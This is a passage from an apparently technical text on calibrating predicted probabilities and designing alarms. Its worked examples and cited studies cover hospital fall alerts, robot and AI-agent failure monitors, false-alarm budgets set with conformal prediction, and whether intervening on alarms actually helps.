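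Calibration can also worsen over time. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* describes a model trained on only 210 cases. Its ECE was 0.058 in cross-validation and 0.353 on patients from 2024. Its Brier score rose from 0.088 to 0.326, which is worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would give. Isotonic regression on the 2024 cohort then reduced the ECE to about zero. If the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same patients, that result was almost guaranteed and doesn't show how well calibrated the model would be on new patients.

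*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that recalibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of its models on later loans by 64% to 93%. The recalibration used outcomes from the later period, which a lender would not yet have, so the paper presents the figure as a diagnosis of what went wrong, not as a correction that anyone could have applied.

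The direction of the drift can be hard to predict. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found that, contrary to expectation, errors in forecasts of ad clicks did not grow steadily with time since training. In one test, all three models predicted too few clicks on Sunday and Monday and too many by Wednesday. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped when a model was badly calibrated. Advertisers can do this because they soon learn whether someone clicked, while a maintenance team may wait months to learn whether a pump would fail.

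### Checking each group and horizon

A model's probabilities can be right on average even if they are wrong at every site. Suppose it gives every patient in two equally large wards a 20% chance of falling, and 30% fall in one ward and 10% in the other. The combined reliability diagram is perfect, but the first ward gets too few warnings and the second too many. Engineers therefore need a separate diagram for each site and each important group of people. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), which predicts cardiovascular disease, plots separate curves for women and men and for different follow-up times. Its predicted risks became somewhat too high at later dates, which fits the falling rate of the disease in Britain.

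The accuracy of a predicted probability can also depend on the horizon. Suppose a network predicts that an engine has 40 cycles left with a standard deviation of 8, but the correct standard deviation is 16. By the bell-curve formula given earlier, the chance of failure within 40 cycles is 50% either way, but the chance within 20 cycles is 11%, and the network predicts 0.6%. Checking the forecast only at 40 cycles would miss this dangerously low prediction.

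Each extra diagram splits the same events into smaller groups, so a hospital with 30 recorded falls can't usefully check ten groups. It can pool records from similar wards or focus on the probabilities that affect what nurses do.

### Calibration where it changes the action

An alarm turns a probability into a choice between acting and waiting. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) assigns a penalty of τ to an unnecessary action and 1 − τ to a missed event. The best rule is then to act whenever the true probability is at least τ. If τ is 50%, predicting 5% when the truth is 1% doesn't change the choice, but predicting 45% when the truth is 55% leads to the wrong one. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), on weather-dependent decisions, likewise argues that forecasts need good calibration mainly where it affects the decision.

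*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines a forecast as decision calibrated if the average loss people expect from acting on it equals the average loss they incur. The definition covers a stated set of decision rules and ways of measuring loss, so several hospitals that measure loss differently could rely on the same model.

For an alarm with one threshold, it is enough to check that the average forecast equals the observed event rate in two groups, the cases that trigger the alarm and the cases that don't. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that if a user knows only that these averages are right, no strategy has a better worst case than acting on the forecasts as they stand.

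Decision calibration is a weaker requirement than full calibration. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and half the alarms have a score of 60% and the other half 90%. An event follows 70% of the alarms in the first group and 80% in the second. The scores in both groups are off by ten points, but the average forecast and the event rate are both 75%, and every alarm is worth acting on. With a threshold of 65%, the same model would raise no alarm for the first group, even though the true probability of an event is 70%. Anyone who changes the threshold therefore has to check the averages again. Model B also meets the requirement at any threshold, so decision calibration doesn't show that a forecast is informative.

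Preciado examines predictive control, in which a controller uses forecasts to plan several steps ahead and picks the plan with the best expected result. In this setting, how much a forecast error matters depends on the situation. Suppose a car's software always gives a 10% chance that a pedestrian will step out, but the true chance is 15% when the car is going fast and 5% when it is going slowly. If the two speeds are equally common, the errors cancel on average. But if a collision does 10 units of harm at high speed and 1 at low speed, the expected harm is 0.775 units per encounter, while the software would calculate 0.55.

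Preciado therefore weights each forecast error by its effect on the chosen plan and requires the weighted average to be zero:

E[r × (Y − V)] = 0

Here r is how much the value of the chosen plan changes per unit of forecast probability. In the car example, the harm per unit of probability is 10 at high speed and 1 at low speed.

To test the idea, Preciado simulated an object that a controller steers towards a target in one of two kinds of wind. A simple model learned to predict the wind from an outside signal, without using the object's position or speed, although these were also related to the wind. Its ECE was only 0.005, but the plans performed about 4% worse than the controller had calculated. Preciado then tried two corrections, each fitted on 10,000 further episodes.

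| | Original forecast | Correction using plan sensitivity | Correction using position, speed and signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Reduction in cost | – | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Chance of crossing a safety limit | 6.2% | 5.4% | 6.1% |

Both corrections improved the decisions but worsened the ECE, so choosing the forecast with the lowest ECE would have led to the most expensive plans. The correction built around the controller's sensitivity to errors did worse than the ordinary one in all 200 repetitions, which suggests that the missing inputs were the main problem. However, it had the lower chance of crossing the safety limit, which the controller was not designed to minimise. Preciado's simulation shows that such errors can arise from an ordinary modelling mistake, but not how common they are in real systems.

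A change in working conditions can also increase the error. When Preciado made fast starts more common, the original forecast's error in estimating cost rose from 0.12 to 0.22, even though the probability of each kind of wind in a given situation stayed the same. A fleet that moves from city streets to motorways could have the same problem even if pedestrians behave as they did before.

Preciado's method assumes that the predicted quantity doesn't depend on the action. This is true of the simulated wind, which the controller can't affect, but not of a patient's fall, which a nurse who answers the alarm may prevent. Preciado notes that forecasts of such events have to be conditional on the action and need their own tests. For example, there would be one probability of a fall if the nurse goes to the bedside and another if nobody does. A later section covers forecasts that alter their own outcomes.

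## Setting the threshold and limiting false alarms

Once a model's probabilities are right, the people who run the alarm can choose a threshold by comparing the cost of acting with the cost of waiting. Suppose that a response costs C, the event costs L, and responding prevents a share e of the events. If the event has probability p, waiting costs pL on average. Responding costs C plus the loss from the events it fails to prevent, (1 − e)pL. Responding is therefore cheaper when

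p > C/(eL)

With C = 1, L = 50 and e = 0.8, the threshold is 1/40, or 2.5%. At that probability, 40 responses cost 40 and prevent an average of 0.8 events, which saves 40. On average, nothing would have happened in 39 of the 40 cases, so an alarm can have very low precision and still be worth responding to.

The formula depends heavily on e, which is easy to overestimate. The table shows what happens if a team assumes that e is 80% and responds to 1,000 alarms, each with a 4% chance of the event.

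| True share of events prevented | Correct threshold | Events prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.5% | 32 | 600 |
| 40% | 5% | 16 | −200 |
| 20% | 10% | 8 | −600 |

If the response works half as well as the team believes, the correct threshold is twice as high, and these 1,000 responses cost more than they save. If e is below 2%, responding costs more than it saves even when the event is certain.

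*Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) also counts the harm done by an unnecessary response. In one example, a bank that blocks an honest customer's credit card on suspicion of fraud may lose the customer. If this harm averages K per false alarm, the threshold becomes (C + K)/(eL + K). With K = 2, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 7.1%.

A later response may also prevent a smaller share of the loss. The Dutch benefits agency UWV can rarely recover money it has already overpaid, so a late investigation saves less than an early one. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues therefore let the threshold change as a case progresses. They choose the thresholds that would have cost the least on past cases, so they don't need calibrated probabilities. In their tests on records of loans, traffic fines and benefits, changing the threshold over time could reduce costs.

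### Fixing a false-alarm budget

A hospital that cannot put a price on a fall, or that has only enough nurses to answer a certain number of alarms, can instead set the highest false-alarm rate it will accept and predict as many falls as possible within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that the cost-based approach requires known costs and does not cap the false-alarm rate.

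Setting the threshold to fit a budget still implies a cost for the event. If the budget leads to a threshold of 20%, and C and e are 1 and 0.8 as before, that threshold minimises costs only if the event costs 6.25. For a hospital that thinks a fall costs 50, the threshold is too high, and it would need to hire more nurses or find a better model.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, warn that a threshold chosen to meet the false-alarm budget on past data is likely to exceed it on new data. Suppose the budget is 5%, and an engineer with 100 safe runs, such as robot tasks that went well, picks a threshold that exactly five of them exceed. The true false-alarm rate will be above 5% about 62% of the time.

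Conformal prediction makes a small correction for this. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the following procedure in *PrefixGuard*, a system that predicts when AI agents will fail at multi-step tasks such as customer service:

1. Collect n safe runs that played no part in training the model.
2. Compute the score throughout each run and keep the highest value.
3. Sort these n values from lowest to highest. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the budget.
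4. Set the threshold just above the kth value. If k is greater than n, there are too few runs to meet the budget, and the alarm must stay off.

With 100 safe runs and a false-alarm budget of 5%, k is 96, so four of the runs exceed the threshold. If a new safe run resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It triggers a false alarm if it lands in the top five, and the chance of that is 5/101, just under 5%.

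As *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains, the guarantee limits the probability that a new successful run will trigger even one false alarm, provided the run is no longer than the calibration length. It holds for any score, even a random one, so it does not guarantee that the alarm will detect failures.

It is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, so a particular set can give a threshold that is too low. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter version that limits the chance of this, as do Tong and colleagues. The table compares the options for 100 safe runs and a 5% budget.

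| Method | Safe runs above the threshold | Average true false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the budget on past runs | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal prediction | 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| Stricter version, 95% confidence | 1 | 2.0% | 4% |

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the small-sample correction, so it treats its stated false-alarm level as approximate. The stricter version needs more data because, with too few safe runs, even the highest observed score can't serve as the threshold (*Neyman-Pearson classification*, 2018). For a 5% false-alarm budget, it needs at least 59 safe runs, compared with 19 for ordinary conformal prediction. For a 1% budget, the minimums are 299 and 99.

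On one customer-service benchmark, all 18 trained versions of the PrefixGuard alarm exceeded their 10% false-alarm budget on new runs. Their average rates ranged from 10.8% to 13.1%, depending on the horizon. All 18 used the same calibration and test runs, so one unlucky split could explain every overrun.

### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

Conformal prediction assumes that calibration runs and new runs are exchangeable, as defined in the previous section. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) discuss what can break this assumption in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. They studied a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre while a technician steers it remotely. They trained a world model only on normal runs to predict what would happen next, and used its uncertainty as the alarm score.

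Scores from neighbouring moments are correlated, so they can't count as separate calibration examples. Ward and colleagues therefore smooth the scores and keep only the maximum from each run. But changes in the surroundings, operator behaviour, worn parts or sensor drift can still shift the scores of safe runs, so that the old threshold produces more or fewer false alarms than intended. For example, a harmless change in background colour might set off the alarm.

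The study also had only seven normal runs for setting the threshold and seven for testing it. The target was a false-alarm rate of at most 15%, and the world model's uncertainty met it with an average rate of 12%. A score based on how smoothly the robot moved gave 35%, and random scores gave 45%, although the guarantee should hold for both. Ward and colleagues suspect that the small sample was responsible. Even if an engineer follows the procedure exactly, a threshold set at the highest of seven safe scores has a true false-alarm rate above 15% about a third of the time.

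Engineers can include some expected changes in the calibration data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) recorded robot runs with added clutter, distracting objects and reworded instructions, and used them for training and calibration. For one control program on a real robot, this raised the average F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. That was still below the 0.73 that an alarm sounding on every run would have scored, because more than half of the test runs failed. For a second program, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for a constant alarm. The extra runs do not restore the formal guarantee, and the alarm may still do badly under changes they don't include.

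Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, set a separate threshold for each moment of a run, because the scores of successful runs rise and fall as a task progresses. A threshold that varies this way is especially sensitive to unfamiliar conditions. They can slow a robot down, so the fortieth step of a new run may no longer correspond to the fortieth step of the calibration runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses one constant threshold instead.

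### Windows, runs and hours

A false-alarm limit of 5% per run is much stricter than one of 5% per window. With 100 independent windows per run, a 5% false-alarm rate per window would produce at least one false alarm in 99.4% of safe runs.

The acoustic hazard study *Evidence of Absence* tests a system that uses microphones on a car's roof to detect vehicles hidden behind blind corners. Isotonic regression made the system's probabilities more accurate, reducing its expected calibration error from 0.167 to 0.034. It could not help the system distinguish hazards from harmless noise, because it never reverses the order of two scores. The study then set thresholds for three false-alarm budgets, each limiting the share of windows in hazard-free recordings that could trigger an alarm.

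| Budget | False alarms an hour | False alarms in the recordings (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of windows | 58 | 6 |
| 2% of windows | 107 | 11 |
| 5% of windows | 262 | 27 |

A 1% budget is less strict than it seems because the system processes sound in steps of a tenth of a second. If each step is a window, there are 36,000 windows an hour, and 1% of them is 360. The reported 58 alarms an hour would then last about six windows each.

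These hourly rates are very uncertain because the study had only about six minutes (0.103 hours) of hazard-free audio. One alarm more or less changes the rate by 9.7 an hour, and the 95% interval for the middle figure runs from 19 to 214 an hour. Even if the system had raised no false alarms in those six minutes, the true rate could have been as high as 29 an hour. To show with 95% confidence that it raises no more than one an hour, the researchers would need about three hours of hazard-free audio without a false alarm.

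False alarms per hour may not be the best measure for a driver either, because all the recordings come from blind junctions, where a car spends little of its time. If the system ran only at such junctions, for ten seconds each, 107 false alarms an hour would mean about three for every ten junctions.

The results also depended on the site and on whether the car was moving. When the researchers set the threshold at four junctions and used it at a fifth, the system detected 86% of hidden vehicles, with 97 false alarms an hour. When they also removed the fifth junction from the classifier's training data, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose to 282 an hour. The car was stationary in these tests. When it was moving, its own noise interfered with the microphones, and the system detected only 29% of vehicles under the 2% limit.

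### An alarm that never sounds

A false-alarm budget can also keep an alarm from ever going off. Besides the main PrefixGuard alarm, Huang and colleagues trained 48 simpler models that are easier for a person to inspect. Each model moves between a limited number of states, each with a fixed risk score. With a budget of 10% of safe runs, 25 of the 48 models raised no alert on any test run, so their false-alarm rate and recall were both zero.

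The budget was too strict for such coarse scores, because many safe runs shared the same highest value. Another set of simple models in the study, built for web-browsing tasks, had the same problem. Under the budget, at most 12 of the 136 safe calibration runs could exceed the threshold, but for every model, at least 15 reached the highest-risk state. Triggering alarms at that state would have exceeded the budget, so the procedure set the threshold above every possible score.

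In another example, 36 of 301 safe runs (12%) reached the riskiest state, so the alarm could not sound under the 10% limit on false alarms, though a 13% limit would have allowed it. In one 96-step run, the main alarm sounded at step 3, but the simple model never raised one.

More detailed scores can solve this problem. On one benchmark, increasing the number of states from about a dozen to about a hundred or more reduced the number of silent models from 13 to 1. Engineers can detect the problem before using an alarm by checking whether any recorded failures would trigger it.

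### Waiting for confirmation

Many false alarms come from a score that exceeds the threshold only briefly. A persistence rule delays the alarm until the score has stayed above the threshold for several windows in a row. If windows were independent, requiring two would reduce a false-alarm rate of 1% to 0.01%. The benefit is smaller in practice because neighbouring windows contain similar sounds or images. The acoustic study measured both the benefit and the cost:

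| Alarm | Average lead time | Hidden vehicles detected | False alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing detector | 2.29 s | 100% | 350 |
| Existing detector with persistence rule | 1.88 s | 88% | 185 |
| New system, 5% budget | 2.15 s | 93% | 262 |
| New system, 2% budget | 1.69 s | 88% | 107 |

The persistence rule nearly halved the false alarms, but it shortened lead time by 0.41 seconds and missed about five of the 42 vehicles. The new system also uses a persistence rule. Tightening its false-alarm budget from 5% to 2% shortened lead time by another 0.46 seconds.

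Requiring k consecutive high-scoring windows delays the alarm by at least k − 1 windows. For a ward camera with back-toback three-second windows, a rule of three adds six seconds. That may be acceptable when a confused patient is slowly climbing out of bed, but the alarm would come too late for a fall half a second away. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues found that waiting for several consecutive high scores reduced costs when they tested it on business records. In those records, however, the length of the wait depends on when the next event is recorded, and at UWV that event might be another overpayment.

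Merging a burst of alarms into one alert, as suggested earlier for the ward camera, doesn't delay the first alert. But if the system then stays silent for five minutes and the patient starts to climb out of bed in that time, the nurse may get the new warning up to five minutes late. A system can reduce the chance of such delays by merging only alarms for the same patient and the same type of danger, and by sending another alert if the patient's risk rises sharply.

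An alarm system can set a low threshold for a cheap warning and a higher one for a more expensive action. A bank might phone a customer when fraud is possible and block the card when it is almost certain. Suppose an event costs $50, a warning costs $1 and prevents 40% of events, and a stronger action costs $10 and prevents 90%. The warning is worthwhile when the probability of the event is above 1/(0.4 × 50), or 5%. The stronger action costs $9 more and prevents another 50% of events, so it is the better choice only when the probability is above 9/(0.5 × 50), or 36%.

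The stronger action starts only after the probability has risen from 5% to 36%. In the earlier example of automatic braking at 80 km/h, the brakes came on 2.5 seconds after the warning. This delay is acceptable only if the stronger action is still effective when it starts, so its value of e must be measured in tests with that shorter lead time.

Forecasting further ahead can sometimes recover warning time lost to a strict threshold. Mahmood and Tran (2026), in *React or Predict*, simulated a wireless sensor that must deliver an alarm before a reading crosses a safety limit. The sensor sends the alarm when it estimates at least an 85% probability that the reading is over the limit or will be at some step within the forecast horizon. Extending the horizon from one step to five raised the share of crossings with a timely alarm from 35% to 52% when the reading oscillated. The share stayed at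 1.3% when the reading drifted back towards its average, because the forecast was then always closer to the average than the current estimate was.

Requiring 95% certainty made timely alarms less likely. Under that requirement, with the oscillating reading and a very unreliable wireless link, a five-step forecast gave a timely alarm for 14.6% of crossings, compared with 0.2% for a sensor that used only its current estimate.

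## Whether acting on the alarm helps

The cost-based threshold depends on how many events a response prevents and how much harm it does when nothing was wrong, and the forecast's accuracy doesn't measure either. An alarm can be right but come too late, or lead to a response that doesn't work. A response can also cause a bad outcome in a case that would have ended well. To measure these effects, researchers have to compare what happens with and without the response. They can't observe both outcomes for a single patient, but they can run a simulated robot or a software agent several times from the same point.

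### Rescued and disrupted cases

A February 2026 study tested alarms on language-model agents, AI models that work through a task in steps, such as looking up facts before answering a question. A small second model, the critic, predicted whether each step would lead to failure. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the step or added a warning to the agent's instructions. The critic was good at telling failing runs from successful ones, with an AUC of 0.94.

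Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails when left alone. Let r be the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). When an agent seldom fails, the intervention has many more successes to disrupt than failures to rescue. The table shows the formula's results for three agents answering questions from HotPotQA, a test that requires combining several facts. The last column shows what happened when the system undid the flagged steps.

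| Agent | Recovery rate r | Disruption rate d | Failure share needed | Actual failure share | Calculated change (points) | Measured change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 25% | 15% | 38% | 30% | −3 | −2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17% | 22% | 56% | 43% | −5 | −2 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12% | 35% | 74% | 36% | −18 | −26 |

The formula correctly predicts that all three agents do worse and that MiniMax does worst. The recovery and disruption rates are rough because they pool two benchmarks and the counts used to calculate them don't match the failure rates reported elsewhere in the study.

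All the disruptions occurred in runs where the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. One agent had the answer immediately when asked which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, but the critic interrupted and the agent began to search. The search triggered another interruption, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

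Even with the best threshold for Qwen, the critic lowered the success rate from 57% to 54%. At its standard threshold, the critic lowered it to 51%. Interrupting equally often but at random lowered it to 49%, so most of the harm came from interrupting at all.

Interventions did help on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The best of four variants raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

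The study also estimated the gain from an oracle critic, which interrupts only the runs that would fail. Its conclusion gives gains of about 1 to 3 points even in favourable conditions, but its HotPotQA results show gains of 4.0 to 7.7 points for the oracle. Either way, most failures remain, because the agents usually still fail after the interruption. Running each task twice and always keeping the better answer would have gained 6.7 to 11 points, but that requires a perfect judge of finished answers.

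The study recommends running a pilot of about 50 tasks, each with and without the intervention, before turning on an alarm. A pilot that small can detect a collapse like MiniMax's but not a small gain or loss. If the intervention disrupted 5 of 35 successes, for example, the true disruption rate could be from about 5% to 30%.

### When the same risk needs a different response

Two cases with the same probability of failure can need opposite responses. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, give the example of two agents that each have an 82% risk of failing. A stronger model could still finish the first agent's task, so handing it over is worthwhile. Nobody could finish the second, so the best choice is to quit. The value of a response is the difference between two expected results, each after subtracting costs:

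advantage = expected result of responding − expected result of continuing

A failure forecast covers only the second term. To measure both terms, Zhang and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed throughout the scale, so no threshold on that score could separate them.

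Better calibration couldn't either, because it changes the scores without changing the order of the cases. Recalibrating one confidence score cut its expected calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the resulting decisions. Training the same kind of predictor to estimate the value of the handover instead of the chance of failure cut the average shortfall relative to the best available choice from 0.513 to 0.094.

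Those comparisons assumed an ideal expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over when a controller called for help. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over less often than one triggered by failure risk (35% against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%). The benefit was small on two sets of reasoning problems.

The best response also depends on the cause of the failure. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, distinguish three reasons why agents fail to fix software bugs. If the bug is too hard for any model, the agent should stop or ask a person. If the model is weak, a stronger one should take over. If the model could fix the bug but this attempt went wrong, the agent should try again.

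The alarms, which were based on the record of the run so far, had an AUC of about 0.62. A score based only on how often other models failed on the same bug had an AUC of 0.92. The alarms did not measurably improve on predictions made from the bug's difficulty and the model's identity. They therefore tended to flag hard bugs, where another attempt is least likely to work.

How a system responds to an alarm can change the result, even when the alarms stay the same. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped coding agents that seemed likely to fail and restarted them. Restarting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, but letting the new attempt inspect and reuse the old one's code changes raised it to 71.8%.

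### The last moment when a response can work

A response may also work early in a run but not later. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for robots that lift and place objects, which marks the last moment when someone could still prevent each failure. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measures this limit by replaying simulated robot runs.

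They used two control models for a robot arm, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed. During each run the software saved the complete state of the simulation every 8 or 10 steps. The researchers then ran 128,340 branches from saved states. In some branches the robot continued the task, while in others it followed a scripted recovery by freezing, releasing anything it was gripping, backing away and resuming the task. Small random changes to the arm's movements made the branches differ.

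The recoverability horizon is the latest saved moment at which at least one available response still has an acceptable chance of success:

H = the latest t at which the best response succeeds with probability τ or more

The researchers set τ at 50% and counted only successes within the run's original limit of 220 steps. A run that never reaches 50% has no horizon. The table shows how many of the failed runs had a horizon.

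| Robot | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by scripted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened further | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, the recovery script more than doubled the number of failures the robot could still have avoided and moved the median horizon from step 44 to step 64. In the last two rows, it made the results worse. The researchers had weakened those robots by adding random errors to their movements, so trying again from the same position often worked, and the script may just have used up time. Whether a situation is recoverable therefore depends on the available response as well as the robot's state.

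Every real monitor in the study sounded more than half of its alarms after the horizon for continuing. The horizon often came early, so these late alarms aren't strong evidence of bad timing. For OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random moment would also have been too late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

Coding agents also go wrong early in a task. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted failed runs from many intermediate points to see how the chance of success changed. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through a run, often when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis, and about six steps later failure was almost certain.

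Restarting at the best measured point would have raised the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting where AI judges identified the first mistake would instead have lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the newest judges also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. Finding the measured restart points took about 331 extra runs per failure, so they can't serve as a live alarm, but they can be used to check whether an alarm comes early enough.

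### How many false alarms a response can afford

Even a timely response may cost more than it saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this for a robot that stops at every alarm, resets and starts again. They did not simulate the resets. They derived the cost from ordinary records of how often runs fail, how long they last and when alarms sound. The highest false-alarm rate at which stopping is no worse than ignoring every alarm is

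f* = [p/(1 − p)] × [R × c × (T − t)] / [Δ + C]

Δ = 1 + c × (u − S)

Losses are measured in resets. The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT in altered scenes, with a simple monitor that sounds an alarm when the arm has made no progress for some time.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
| R | Share of failures with an alarm (recall) | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one time step | 0.1/97 |
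| T | Length of a failed run | 220 steps |
| t | Average time of a correct alarm | step 133.0 |
| u | Average time of a false alarm | step 61.9 |
| S | Average natural length of the successful runs it interrupts | 116.0 steps |
| C | Average cost of completing a task if nobody intervenes | 0.2972 |

With this value of c, a typical successful run of 97 steps counts as a tenth of a reset. The numerator of the second fraction is the time saved by stopping failures early. A correct alarm saves 87 steps, so with a recall of 0.879 the average saving per failure is 0.0788 resets.

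The bottom is the cost of a false alarm. The robot pays for one reset but avoids the last 54 steps of the interrupted run, so Δ is 0.944. It then has to do the task again, which costs another 0.297. Each false alarm therefore costs about 1.241 resets. The first fraction, 0.159, is the number of failures per success. Together,

f* = 0.159 × 0.0788/1.241 ≈ 1.01%

The researchers had set the monitor's threshold to interrupt 5% of successful runs, but on new runs it interrupted 7.25%. Per attempt, it prevented about 0.011 resets and caused about 0.078 unnecessary ones. Each completed task took 0.0835 more resets than if the robot had ignored the alarm. For π0.5, the same kind of monitor had a false-alarm rate of 7.04%, well above the 0.45% maximum at which it would not have added resets overall.

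An ideal detector would recognise every failure at the first step, so R would be 1 and t would be 0. Even then, the highest tolerable false-alarm rate for OpenVLA-OFT would be only 2.78% to 3.32%, depending on when the false alarms came and which runs they interrupted. The paper's introduction gives this range, while its abstract gives 2.0% to 3.3% because it also includes π0.5, for which the range is 2.02% to 2.39%.

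These limits are strict because all 262 failed runs in the simulation only ran out of time, without breaking anything or hurting anyone. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and a correct alarm always prevented it, the monitor's break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 11%, and the same alarms would be worth acting on. The result concerns saving time, and a robot working next to people would need a different calculation.

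### Monitors that detect failures but don't save anything

Developers usually choose a monitor by how well and how early it detects failures. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared such measures with the consequences of acting on the alarms. They judged 15 combinations of a monitor and a set of test runs on five measures of detection or timing, making 75 pass-or-fail judgments. A monitor passed on a measure if the whole confidence interval for its result was better than the reference value.

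| Test | Passed |
|---|---|
| Detection and timing measures | 61 of 75 |
| Lower cost than random alarms at the same rate | 5 of 15 |
| Lower cost than never intervening | 0 of 15 |

The verdicts overlap, so they aren't 75 separate experiments. A zero in the last row means no monitor was shown to save money, which doesn't mean they were all shown to lose it. In three of six tests in a separate analysis of the weakened robots, a learned monitor cost less than never intervening. Its largest saving came where 34% of runs failed, which fits the formula, because stopping can save more when more runs fail.

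Random alarms are a poor reference, because beating them shows only that a monitor wastes less than random stopping does. The researchers compared a rate-matched random alarm, which sounds as often as the real monitor, with a monitor whose scores they had deliberately reversed. The reversed monitor beat the random alarm on all four sets of runs.

The high detection scores are also partly an artefact of run length. Every failed run lasted until the 220-step limit, so counting the steps in a finished run separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers looked only at the early part of each run, the no-progress monitor's AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

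Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery made the extra cost 3 to 13 times smaller, but on the two main sets of runs, no monitor did demonstrably better than never intervening. The researchers also tried choosing thresholds to minimise cost, and in five of eight cases the alarm then never sounded on the test runs.

A less disruptive response can work better. Many robots carry out a long series of planned movements before looking at the scene again. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict what the camera should see during those movements. If the view differs too much from the prediction, the robot rewrites the rest of the plan, which takes about 0.3 seconds and preserves the work already done.

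In simulated tests with deliberate disturbances, rewriting the robot's plan rescued 16.9% of runs and harmed 2.8%, while waiting for the next scheduled look rescued 7.4% and harmed 4.8%. In ordinary simulated runs, the system raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%. These robots failed far more often than those in the main RESCUE tests, and false alarms did much less harm. If only a few movements remain in the plan when a correct warning comes, there may be too little left to rewrite.

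### Choosing a response

An alarm doesn't have to stop anything. The people who design it can choose from a range of responses.

| Response | Reversibility | Delay | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the forecast | Nothing to reverse | Too late for this event | Storage, and possible misuse of the record |
| Inform someone | They can ignore it | Their reaction time | Their attention |
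| Ask a person to decide | Full, until they act | Seconds to hours | Their time |
| Slow down | Usually full | Often under a second | Lost time |
| Stop | A pause is reversible, a reset loses work | Often under a second | Lost work, or a new danger |

Halving a robot's speed also doubles the time before it reaches a person standing in its path, which may give someone time to decide whether to stop it.

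Under industrial guidance from the International Society of Automation, engineers record the consequence, the operator's action and the priority for each alarm. The society's standard defines an alarm as signalling a condition "requiring a timely response" (quoted in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*). By that definition, a forecast that nobody can usefully act on should be logged rather than raised as an alarm.

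Guidance on medical alarms, reproduced in Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, bases an alarm's priority mainly on how severe the harm would be and how quickly it would develop. It recommends the lowest priority that the risk allows. It describes an automatic safeguard as highly desirable, if not essential, where harm could develop too fast for an operator to respond.

The main argument for automatic action is that people can be too slow. If a person needs five seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and respond, an alarm with a three-second lead time can help only if a machine acts. But automatic action is justified only if the response works in the time left and prevents more harm than its errors cause.

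The case for human review is strongest when the response targets a person. Someone who is wrongly stopped is harmed by an error in a system they didn't choose, and an apology doesn't undo a search or an arrest. A reviewer can also look for evidence the model lacks, for example by watching for another minute or asking a question. But review delays the response, and a later section examines whether reviewers catch errors.

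### Emergency braking and a police stop

Automatic action makes sense for emergency braking because a driver who hasn't reacted to the warning has little time left. The car can release the brakes as soon as the danger passes.

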